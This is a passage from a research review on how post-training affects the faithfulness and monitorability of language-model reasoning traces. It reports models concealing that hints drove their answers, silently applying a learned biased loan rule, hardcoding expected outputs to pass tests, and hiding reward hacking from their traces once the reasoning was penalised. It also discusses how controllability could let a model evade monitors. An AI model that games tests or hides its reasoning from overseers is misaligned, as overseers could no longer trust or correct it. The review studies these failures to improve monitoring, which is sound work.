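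CIR and SR rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On the other tasks, SR fell in 63% of cases. The threshold is probably specific to these tasks, because Yu and colleagues saw both measures rise with a smaller accuracy gain, from 11% to 56%, on the hardest problems in the MATH collection. CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. They suggest that the model could not learn these problems without writing better intermediate steps.

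### How earlier SFT changes the effect of RL

Yu and colleagues also tested whether SFT before RL could prevent the decline. For eight tasks on which both scores had ended near zero, they had o3-mini, a stronger model, write solutions. They then fine-tuned the small model on the reasoning in those solutions, without the final answers, and ran the same RL as before.

| Expert traces used for SFT | CIR after RL | SR after RL |
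|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Both scores kept rising during RL, so RL added to the gains from SFT. Accuracy also improved, from about 30% without SFT to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of traces.

The SR result is less surprising given that o3-mini was prompted to write steps from which a verifier could work out the same answer, which is almost exactly what SR measures. Ordinary distillation, which uses traces not written for a verifier, might have a smaller effect on SR. The rise in CIR is stronger evidence because the prompt included no similar instruction for what CIR measures. Some of that rise may reflect longer traces, though, since CIR and trace length correlated at 0.7 in a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same study.

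The content of the SFT examples also mattered in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, a chess study by Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026). They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each of two kinds of example, mixed with a small amount of other chess data. One kind gave a position and the best move, with no reasoning. The other gave the best line of play for the next four to six moves, counting each side's moves separately, and then an estimate of how much the position would change. Both models then received the same RL, with rewards for their answers.

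Both models became much stronger, but only the one trained on single moves started to give answers unconnected to its reasoning. In one example, its reasoning covered moving the king to f2 and using the rooks, but its answer was b2 to b3, which it had never mentioned. The researchers suggest that this model had learned to choose good moves internally without learning to explain them. Training on lines of play may have taught the other model to follow a position forward, a skill it could use in its written reasoning.

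gpt-oss-120B rated traces from 1 to 10 for effectiveness, efficiency and faithfulness. The single-move model's average rating fell from 5.0 to 2.2 during RL, while the rating of the model trained on lines of play went from 4.9 to 5.1. But in smaller runs, with a quarter as much SFT data and half as many RL problems, the average rating also fell for the model trained on lines of play, from 4.7 to 3.1.

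A judge can detect when a trace doesn't match a move, but not whether a matching argument produced the move. The drops in faithfulness are therefore more convincing than the scores of the models that stayed consistent. The judge's faithfulness ratings also correlated only moderately with those of two of the researchers (0.68 and 0.43).

Counting factual errors in a model's traces can mislead analysts about why its answers improved. During RL, the share of legal moves among those mentioned in the single-move model's traces rose from 48% to 83%, even as the traces became less connected to its answers. An analyst who counted false statements about the board would have recorded a large improvement in factual accuracy and might have credited it for the model's stronger play. The same doubt applies to the similar fall in factual errors in the field theory study.

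### Separating the stages of training

Most released models go through several kinds of training, so comparing two of them rarely isolates the effect of RL. In a 2026 follow-up to the eleven-model hint study, Dhoot tested OLMo-3 at four public checkpoints, taken after pretraining, SFT, DPO and RLVR. Each checkpoint answered 100 exam questions 20 times, with a block of metadata that listed a wrong answer. Dhoot measured how often the model followed the hint and, when it did, how often its trace concealed the hint's influence.

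| Checkpoint | Followed the hint | Concealed the hint when following it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | about 1 in 10 | Highest of the four |
| After SFT | Nearly twice as often, the highest of the four | 43%, the lowest of the four |
| After DPO | Slightly less often than after SFT | More than half |
| After RLVR | Lowest of the four | About the same as after DPO |

Concealment had already risen during DPO, before RL, so comparing only the SFT model with the final one would have wrongly suggested that RL caused the rise. Comparing the pretrained model with the final one would have misleadingly suggested that later training made the model more open. Most of the pretrained model's apparent concealment came from its inability to write a proper trace. In 85% of those cases, it rambled for tens of thousands of characters, often repeating the question.

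After SFT, the model often worked out the right answer in its trace, noted that the metadata gave a different one, and switched to that. After DPO, it more often changed a constant or dropped a minus sign without saying so, so that the calculation gave the hinted option. This happened in 42% of the cases Dhoot examined. An error analyst would record these changes as mathematical errors, although the model made them to fit the hint.

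Dhoot did not examine what DPO rewarded. The preferred responses may have contained more confident derivations and fewer open doubts, which would explain the change, but testing this would require looking at the training pairs.

The concealment rate also covers only the answers that followed the hint, and this group changed between checkpoints. Suppose, for illustration, that the SFT model followed the hint in 19% of its answers and a later model did so in 16%. With concealment rates of 43% and 52%, each model would have followed the hint and concealed it in about 8% of all its answers. DPO may therefore have changed how the model described its mistakes more than how often a concealed hint caused one.

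The pattern was similar on a second set of 60 questions, though with more uncertainty. All the models came from one family, and the training stages always came in the same order, so DPO's effect might depend on the SFT before it.

*Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou, 2025) compares the two methods directly, using Qwen2.5 models of four sizes trained on school-level word problems. At 14 billion parameters, the two methods had almost the same accuracy (75.5% for GRPO and 74.0% for DPO), but GRPO scored higher on both measures of faithfulness. A judge model rated GRPO's traces at 0.75 out of 1 and DPO's at 0.58. On an automatic test of whether the reasoning implied the reference explanation, GRPO scored 0.49 and DPO scored 0.31.

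Neither measure shows how a model reached its answer, for the reasons Jacovi and Goldberg gave. GRPO training also rewarded consistent numbers within the trace, which could have raised both scores directly. The study did not report scores from before training, so it can't show whether either method made traces better or worse. At 3 billion parameters, GRPO's accuracy was only 5.5%, which Mohammadi and colleagues attribute to unsuitable training settings.

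### Learning a rule without stating it

RL can also teach a model a new rule that never appears in its traces. *Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary 2025 write-up, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to assess invented loan applications. The reward favoured approving every Canadian and rejecting every American, whatever their finances. After about 150 steps of GRPO, the model had learned the rule, which it later followed on 99.5% of 2,000 new applications.

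The model never gave nationality as a reason in its traces. It mentioned nationality in 43.9% of cases, compared with 42.8% before training, usually while restating the application. Instead, it interpreted the same finances differently depending on the applicant's nationality. It treated a $1,090 shortfall as a minor concern for a 65-year-old Canadian and as a serious risk for an otherwise identical American.

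These traces still seem to have influenced the decisions. The researchers took 1,200 cases in which the trace did not mention nationality, switched the nationality in the prompt and kept the trace fixed. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. The model would therefore score well on a test of dependence but almost as badly as possible on a test of disclosure.

The researchers also tried rules based on other attributes, such as age, education and income. Before RL, they measured whether the model was right more often when its trace used the relevant attribute. RL tended to make the model cite the attribute more often if it was, and less often if it was right less often. This fits the way GRPO works, because if a chat model has learned not to justify loan decisions by nationality, GRPO has no such traces to reinforce. The changes were small for most attributes, and the researchers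 had trouble deciding when a trace had used one.

A 2025 Anthropic study by Chen, Benton and colleagues found a more extreme result. They trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet with RL on questions where a hint pointed to a wrong answer and the reward favoured that answer. The model learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of prompts. In most test settings, it mentioned doing so in its reasoning traces less than 2% of the time, and it often invented an argument for the wrong answer.

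Both experiments used rules that a model can apply in a single pass. They therefore don't show whether a model could learn a long, complicated strategy without writing any of it down, and neither do tests with simple hints.

### Early gains from ordinary RL

Chen, Benton and colleagues expected RL on harder tasks to increase disclosure, because a model that relies more on its trace should be less able to leave things out of it. They trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and programming problems, then ran hint tests. According to Anthropic, disclosure at first rose from its starting level by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another. It then levelled off at 28% on the MMLU exam questions and 20% on the harder GPQA questions, despite much more training. If the 63% applies to MMLU and the 41% to GPQA, and both measure the full rise to the plateau,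 disclosure started at about 17% on MMLU and 14% on GPQA.

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested how general such gains are. They cite a similar pattern of early gains, often followed by a plateau or decline, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI. In their own experiments, they trained Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with GRPO on different kinds of problem. A second model read the traces, mostly from hint tests, and the researchers calculated

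$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{specificity}$$

For the hint tests, sensitivity is roughly the share of hint-driven answers that the monitor catches, and specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.25. The next table shows the gains, averaged over the two models:

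| Training problems | Gain by step 300 | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction following only | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Programming only | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics only | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science only | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The way Xiong and colleagues calculated these gains exaggerates the early rise. They compared the starting model with the best checkpoint in the first 300 steps, and the best of several noisy scores will usually be higher than the first even if the model hasn't improved. They then measured the later gain from that inflated peak, which makes further improvement harder to detect. The differences between types of training data are more informative because the same method applies to all of them.

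Training on instruction-following problems, where a model is rewarded for meeting specific constraints, gave the most consistent improvement. Adding 600 steps of this after general training raised the best score from 0.54 to 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the smaller model. Greater ability did not explain the gains, since training the smaller model only on instruction following made it easier to monitor but substantially worse at other tasks. Training Qwen3-4B on science problems made it harder to monitor on programming questions.

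The difficulty of the training problems mattered too. The smaller model averaged 0.39 after RL on easy mathematics problems but 0.21 after RL on hard ones, which is no better than a coin toss. Xiong and colleagues think the model solved the hard problems too rarely for RL to make its reasoning more consistent. In their data, checkpoints with less varied responses were usually easier to monitor.

The easier-to-monitor checkpoints tended to give more weight to the prompt and less to the trace while writing answers, so higher monitorability did not necessarily mean that answers relied more on the trace. Xiong and colleagues warn that a model could do well on hint tests by paying close attention to the prompt, without basing its answer on its written reasoning. They also changed the conclusions of traces and checked whether the answers changed to match. For Qwen3-4B, the results of this test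 mostly agreed with the monitorability scores, but for the smaller model the agreement varied widely between subjects.

### Control over the trace

Hint tests measure what a model usually discloses in its trace. Safety researchers also want to know how well a model can change what appears there, which they call controllability. A model with this ability might keep incriminating reasoning out of its trace when it detects monitoring.

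Getting a model to evade a monitor on purpose is difficult, so Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed a substitute test in March 2026. According to *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), the test measures how well a model follows instructions about the text of its trace, such as an instruction to solve a problem without using a certain word in its reasoning.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that RL and training on text written by other models can both increase controllability. Better pretraining also improves unwritten reasoning, and OpenAI takes these findings together as a sign that models will become harder to monitor as developers scale them up.

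That forecast is compatible with the gains Xiong and colleagues found, because the two concern different measures. A model may disclose a hint more often by default and also be better at leaving it out when told to. Instruction-following training could plausibly improve both, though Xiong and colleagues did not test how well models control what appears in the trace.

In a comparison of twelve models, *The First Few Tokens Matter* found that the ability to add material to a reasoning trace or change its style was mostly associated with higher monitorability, while the ability to suppress material was sometimes associated with lower monitorability. A single controllability score that combines these abilities could therefore rise without the model becoming harder to monitor. Because the comparison is across different models, it can't show that gaining any of these abilities changes monitorability.

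### Why the results disagree

| Study | Training | Measure | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | RL on 40 tasks | Dependence and sufficiency | Fell on 19 and 17 tasks |
| Yu and colleagues | SFT on expert traces, then RL | Dependence and sufficiency | Both rose |
| Dionisopoulos and colleagues | SFT on single moves, then RL | Judge's rating of whether the trace fits the move | Fell during RL |
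| Dionisopoulos and colleagues | SFT on lines of play, then RL | Same rating | Largely held up in the longer runs |
| Dhoot | SFT, then DPO, then RLVR | Disclosure of a wrong hint | Highest after SFT, fell under DPO, barely moved under RLVR |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | GRPO or DPO | Ratings of the text | GRPO higher at 14B; no untrained baseline |
| *Do models say what they learn?* | RL on a biased loan rule | Disclosure of the rule | Little change for most attributes |
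| Anthropic | RL on mathematics and programming | Disclosure of hints | Rose, then levelled off |
| Xiong and colleagues | RL on several types of problem | Success of a monitor | Usually rose early; depended on the data |
| OpenAI | RL and model-written data | Control over the trace | Can rise |

Some of these disagreements arise because the studies measure faithfulness differently. The loan model's decisions depended on its traces, but the traces never disclosed the rule, so the model is faithful by a test of dependence and unfaithful by a test of disclosure. The rows for Dhoot and Anthropic are more comparable because both measure whether models disclose hints. But Dhoot compared OLMo-3 only at the start and end of its RLVR stage, which followed DPO, while Anthropic reported disclosure throughout an RL run. Dhoot's comparison would therefore miss an early rise and later fall in disclosure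 during RLVR.

Task difficulty explains more of the conflict, but harder problems don't consistently bring larger or smaller gains. Yu and colleagues found the largest declines on tasks a model could learn to answer without a reasoning trace, and gains on hard mathematics. Xiong and colleagues found the smallest gains when the training problems were hard. These results are compatible if RL helps most on problems that need written steps and that the model already solves often enough to earn rewards.

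Both Xiong and colleagues and Anthropic found less disclosure on harder questions. This does not necessarily contradict the idea that hard problems force a model to show its reasoning, because a model that cannot solve a hard question can still copy a simple hint. In METR's experiments, where disclosure was nearly complete, the hint itself was hard to decode.

The evidence on model size is weaker. Yu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with low scores on most tasks, while SR generally improved in their 7-billion-parameter model. But they chose the tasks to suit a 3-billion-parameter model, so the tasks were harder for the small model and easier for the large one. Lanham and colleagues found that a much larger model depended less on its traces than a smaller one did, so the trend from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters may not continue.

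Earlier training had a clearer effect. Across Yu and colleagues' 40 tasks, scores before RL correlated with scores after it, at 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR. Their SFT experiment supports a causal link, since adding expert traces changed the outcome of the same RL. In the chess study, the results of the same RL also depended on the SFT data.

The field theory model had several of the conditions that favour faithfulness. It had already learned to write long traces before RL, and it solved 39% of the easy problems, so it could earn rewards regularly. Xiong and colleagues also found that RL on mathematics at first made a smaller related model easier to monitor. None of this guarantees that the field theory model's traces stayed faithful, and there is even less evidence about the SFT model, which learned from a teacher's ordinary traces.

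Woodward and colleagues could check this by cutting short the traces of all three models on the same problems and measuring how much the answers depended on them. They could also alter a correct formula in each trace and see how often the final code changed to match. If the RL model wrote the right formula more often but its code followed the formula less often, the drop in factual errors would be a poor explanation for its higher accuracy.

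## Training that rewards or penalises the trace itself

In the field theory study, RL graded only the final code, so any change in the faithfulness of the traces was a side effect. Developers can also grade the trace. With GRPO, the simplest way is to add a second term to the reward for attempt $i$:

$$r_i = r_i^{\text{answer}} + \lambda\, g(\text{trace}_i)$$

Here $g$ scores the trace and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that score, which becomes a penalty when $\lambda$ is negative. When every attempt at a problem succeeds, ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from that problem, but differences in $g$ still produce advantages. Training can therefore keep changing how a model writes its traces after its answers have stopped changing.

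### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally covered the model's written reasoning too. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the intended task, for example by writing code that only works on the test cases.

According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms in the traces became 61% less frequent during the run, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the trace didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

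If the hacks themselves also increased by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start would have changed as follows:

| | Start of training | End of training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 | +26% |
| Mentioned in the trace | 88.8 | 80.1 | −10% |
| Not mentioned | 11.2 | 45.9 | about four times as many |

Mentions of hacking in the traces fell sharply while the behaviour got worse, so a search for hacking terms would have wrongly suggested a large improvement. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. But the run was small and did not produce a released model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other training.

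As a simplified example, suppose a hack earns a reward of 1 and loses $\lambda$ if the grader notices it, which happens with probability $d$. Its expected reward is $1 - \lambda d$. With $\lambda = 1$, a hack that the grader notices 90% of the time earns 0.1 on average, and one that it notices 40% of the time earns 0.6. A grader that reads the trace will usually notice a hack more often if the trace discusses it, so the penalty discourages writing about hacking as well as hacking itself.

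Google cites this run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* similarly argues that ordinary RL never penalises the content of a trace, so a model has no incentive to leave anything out of it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that this protection is incomplete, because a model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking traces even when the grader sees only the final output. Safe-looking traces may also make safe outputs more likely, in which case RL reinforces both. The paper proposes two remedies, which gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than regular training.

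### Error counts when training has graded the trace

An error count can mislead in the same way as the count of hacking terms. Let $E$ be the number of errors a model makes and $v$ the share of them that a reader can see in its traces. With a prime for the values after training, the number of visible errors changes by a factor of

$$\frac{E'v'}{E\,v}$$

In the Google example, the factor for hacks is $1.26 \times 0.636 / 0.888 = 0.90$. If a penalty lowered $v$ from 90% to 60% and the model made as many errors as before, an analyst would count a third fewer errors.

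The failed rollouts offer a partial check. If errors have disappeared from the text but not from the reasoning, more wrong answers should have traces in which the analyser finds no major error. Bugs in the final code are a safer measure, because the analyser can find them without the trace. Researchers can check for factual errors by asking both versions of the model for the relevant formulas directly.

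The best language-model judge in *ReasoningLens* missed far more logical errors than formal ones, so using its verdicts to penalise faulty steps would discourage formal errors more consistently. If the same judge then counted the errors after training, it would miss many of those its penalty had failed to discourage, so a different judge, or people, should do that count.

Counts of self-correction are even easier to change. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty meant to stop the Instruct version of a model from thinking aloud in its answers. The penalty reduced the reward for correct responses that contained words such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm". Near the end of training, mathematics responses averaged 0.6 of these words, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. The rate per 1,000 characters fell less, from 0.75 to 0.21, which implies that the responses also became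 about 70% shorter. These counts cannot show whether the model checked its work less or only stopped using these words when it did.

SFT also trains the trace directly, since its loss covers every token. The field theory model's backtracking rate halved after SFT on a teacher's successful traces, but for this reason the drop is weak evidence that the model needed fewer corrections. The RL model's reward did not depend on its trace, but earlier training may have shaped how its starting model wrote. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* reviews what developers have published about training open-weight models to identify practices that could affect traces. Anyone counting errors in such a model also needs this information.

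### Rewarding dependence and sufficiency

A penalty on content can make a trace less informative. Yu and colleagues tried rewarding traces for being informative instead. They added either the sufficiency score (SR) or the causal importance score (CIR) to the ordinary reward:

$$r_i = r_i^{\text{answer}} + \alpha\,\text{SR}_i \qquad\text{or}\qquad r_i = r_i^{\text{answer}} + \beta\,\text{CIR}_i$$

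To save computation, they measured CIR by cutting each trace at every tenth of its length instead of at every token. Of the weights they tried, 1.0 worked best for both scores. The next table shows what that weight does to an invented group of four attempts:

| Attempt | Advantage, answer reward only | Advantage with SR added |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sufficient trace | +1 | +1.41 |
| Right answer, insufficient trace | +1 | 0 |
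| Wrong answer, sufficient trace | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, insufficient trace | −1 | −1.41 |

With the extra reward, a wrong answer with a sufficient trace gets the same advantage as a right answer with an insufficient one. Although this could have reduced accuracy, the models ended up about as accurate as with ordinary RL, and their traces contained more of the intermediate steps needed for the task. Unlike the SFT experiment in the same study, this method needed no expert traces. It did not reliably improve performance on tasks where the model's accuracy started near zero, since the extra reward carries no information about how to solve them.

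The gains remained under the stricter version of SR, so the models were not simply copying the question into their traces. Rewarding SR also generally raised CIR, and rewarding CIR raised SR. These cross-score gains are better evidence than a rise in the rewarded score alone, because the other score was not a training target.

Both scores can still rise for the wrong reasons. The CIR reward may favour traces that state their conclusion late, as well as traces with useful steps. Neither score measures whether a trace discloses that a hint influenced the answer. A trace that invents a clear argument for a hinted answer can be sufficient, and the answer may depend on it. Anthropic found such arguments when it trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to follow wrong hints, and these rewards would do little to discourage them.

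### Changing what the model learns from each attempt

Jia and colleagues left the reward alone and changed the way RL updates the model's weights. They wanted training to strengthen the route from the prompt through the trace to the answer, and not the direct route from prompt to answer. They compared four methods:

- **Update mask:** during the update, answer tokens cannot use the hidden states of the prompt.
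- **Gradient mask:** answer tokens can use the prompt as normal, but the update does not strengthen that connection.
- **CoT Gradient:** only the positions in the trace contribute directly to the change in the weights.
- **FACT:** the update disturbs the prompt's hidden states and trains the model to cope with the disturbance.

CoT Gradient gave the most consistent results. For a layer with inputs $X$, weights $W$ and constant term $b$, it computes

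$$Y = (X \odot m)\,W + (X \odot (1-m))\,\text{sg}(W) + b$$

The mask $m$ is 1 at positions in the trace and 0 elsewhere, and "sg" means the training software treats $W$ as fixed. The output $Y$ is unchanged, but the prompt and answer positions no longer contribute directly to changes in $W$.

In one experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters learned arithmetic from prompts that included a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. With ordinary RL, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses and seldom mentioned them. All four methods made mentions much more common, and CoT Gradient also made the model considerably more accurate when the guess was wrong. However, any trace containing the guessed number counted as a mention, even if the number came from an invented calculation. In a more convincing second test, Jia and colleagues changed the number in either the prompt or the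 trace and compared the effects on the answer. Under ordinary RL, the prompt came to matter more than the trace, while under the first three methods the trace mattered at least about as much as the prompt.

Another experiment rewarded models for repairing code so that it passed a set of visible tests. With every method, the models learned to pass nearly all of these tests, often by storing the expected outputs in a table, but they passed only about 32% of hidden tests. Traces from ordinary RL almost never showed the table. CoT Gradient, the update mask and FACT did not stop the cheating, but their traces showed the table much more often.

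In the strongest test, Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary mathematics problems, then added wrong hints, which had not appeared in training, to 1,000 new problems. The model trained with CoT Gradient matched the one trained with ordinary RL in accuracy without hints, and the two followed wrong hints about equally often. During ordinary RL, the model became less likely to acknowledge a hint it had followed, whereas explicit acknowledgement stayed stable with CoT Gradient. Looser signs of the hint appeared in about 90% of the traces in which the CoT Gradient model followed it. The method therefore seems mainly to have kept explicit acknowledgement from declining, rather than increasing it.

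### Rewarding traces that are informative about the output

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a trace for making the model's own output more predictable. They sample $n$ attempts at the same prompt $x$. For each output $o_i$, they calculate its probability after its own trace $z_i$ and its average probability $\bar p_i$ after the traces of all the attempts:

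$$r_i^{\text{MI}} = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\,\log\frac{\pi(o_i \mid x, z_i)}{\bar p_i} \qquad\text{where}\qquad \bar p_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\pi(o_i \mid x, z_j)$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the length of the output, and MI is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of three others. The average over the four traces is 0.275, so the reward is $\log(0.8/0.275) = 1.07$. If the answer has a probability of 0.8 after all four traces, the reward is 0. A good trace therefore earns little reward when every attempt at a problem gives the same answer.

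Anwar and colleagues added a cap on the reward for the most informative quarter of traces in each group, which directs training towards the rest. They also limited how far the model could change the outputs that follow a given trace, because it could otherwise earn the reward by giving its words new private meanings. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model gets no feedback about what a particular monitor would miss.

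They tested the method on a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct whose earlier training had taught it to cheat on programming tests without revealing this to a monitor. Separate tests identified the cheating, and a fixed monitor read only the traces:

| | Before | MI reward only | MI reward with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that cheated | 86.3% | 10.7% | 26.6% |
| Attempts with correct code | 11.2% | 20.7% | 48.6% |
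| Cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| False alarms on other attempts | 2.9% | 20.1% | 3.9% |

With the limit, undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all attempts to 17%, mostly because the model cheated less. If the monitor had caught the same share of cheating as before, the figure would still have fallen to 26%, so more informative traces account for only about 9 points of the drop. Anwar and colleagues distinguish "revelation", where the model behaves as before but its trace now shows that behaviour, from "replacement", where the model both reasons and behaves differently. Both make a model safer, but a fall in cheating does not by itself show that the traces have become more faithful.

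The method also repaired some of the damage from training GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces. That training had lowered a judge's average rating for coverage and legibility on GPQA-Diamond from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The method recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the savings in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24%. For models without such damage, it improved predictions of unsafe behaviour on three benchmarks.

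### Predicting what the model would do otherwise

A trace may be informative about an output without explaining what caused it. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, address this by rewarding traces that, as Jia and colleagues put it, help a simulator predict the model's behaviour on altered inputs. A simple form of such a reward, for $m$ altered prompts $x'_j$, is

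$$g(z) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[\,S(x, z, x'_j) = M(x'_j)\,\big]$$

where $S$ is the answer that the simulator predicts from the original prompt $x$ and trace $z$, and $M$ is the answer the model really gives. Suppose a model follows a professor's wrong suggestion, and would answer differently without it. A trace that credits the suggestion lets the simulator predict the change, while one that presents an invented calculation leads it to expect the same answer.

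This reward checks the trace against the model's behaviour rather than a reader's opinion of the trace. But it covers only the alterations the researchers think of, and a model can also raise its reward by becoming more predictable. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, add that the training and tests used only questions with two options, where a guess is right half the time. They also object that a mutual-information reward can favour details irrelevant to what a monitor is meant to detect.

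Fu and colleagues trained models to describe how added information, suggested answers or pressure in a prompt affected their responses, including when the models rejected it. They tried SFT, RL with language models as judges, and a method in which the model learns from a better-informed copy of itself. All three methods generally improved results on a separate benchmark with several monitors.

Their analysis also shows how such results can mislead. Let $p_1$ be how often a model gives a target answer with a hint and $p_0$ how often without it. At least a share $R = (p_1 - p_0)/p_1$ of the target answers given with the hint are ones that the hint caused. If a monitor flags a share $T$ of all the target answers given with the hint, the share $r_c$ that it catches of those the hint caused lies between two limits:

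$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{T+R-1}{R}\right) \le r_c \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{T}{R}\right)$$

With $p_1 = 50\%$, $p_0 = 20\%$ and $T = 70\%$, the monitor may catch between half and all of the hint-caused answers. Many evaluations report only the upper limit. For one model and task, a score based on the upper limit rose by 12.45 points after training, while the score based on the lower limit fell by 6.22. The two limits can move in opposite directions without any change in what the monitor flags. For example, if $T$ stays at 70% and $R$ falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the upper limit rises from 78% to 100% and the lower limit falls from 67% to 57%.

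### Telling a more faithful trace from a higher score

Rewards for faithfulness avoid the specific incentive in the Google run, because omitting relevant information usually lowers the reward instead of raising it. They still carry the general risk of training on an imperfect measure. That risk is greatest when a judge reads the trace, since training can favour whatever wording convinces the judge. Anwar and colleagues cite earlier work in which directly rewarding a monitor's accuracy brought only limited and inconsistent gains. Jia and colleagues' method does not score the trace, so its success on unfamiliar hints is the most persuasive of these results, though it comes from one model.

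A good test would compare three copies of the same model: one trained on answers alone, one with a penalty on the trace and one with a faithfulness reward. Researchers would test all three on kinds of hint and shortcut that were absent from training, using a new monitor. They would have to identify influenced answers by comparing responses to prompts with and without the hint, and identify shortcuts with hidden tests, because relying on the trace would miss cases where it leaves out the hint or shortcut. They would also edit the reasons stated in the traces to see whether the answers changed accordingly.

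| Result compared with training on answers alone | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The monitor catches more, false alarms do not rise, and answers follow the edits | The traces are more faithful |
| The rewarded score rises, but the monitor catches no more | The model has learned to satisfy the score |
| The monitor catches more, but false alarms rise as much | The model mentions hints whether or not they matter |
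| The monitor catches more, but answers ignore the edits | The model discloses influences without relying on its written reasons |

The comparison should also report undetected cases as a share of all attempts, because a model that rarely follows hints can do little harm even if it conceals most of the ones it follows. If developers keep adjusting the training until the results improve, they are selecting for good results on that test, which makes it less informative. They then need new hints and a different monitor to find out whether the traces have changed.
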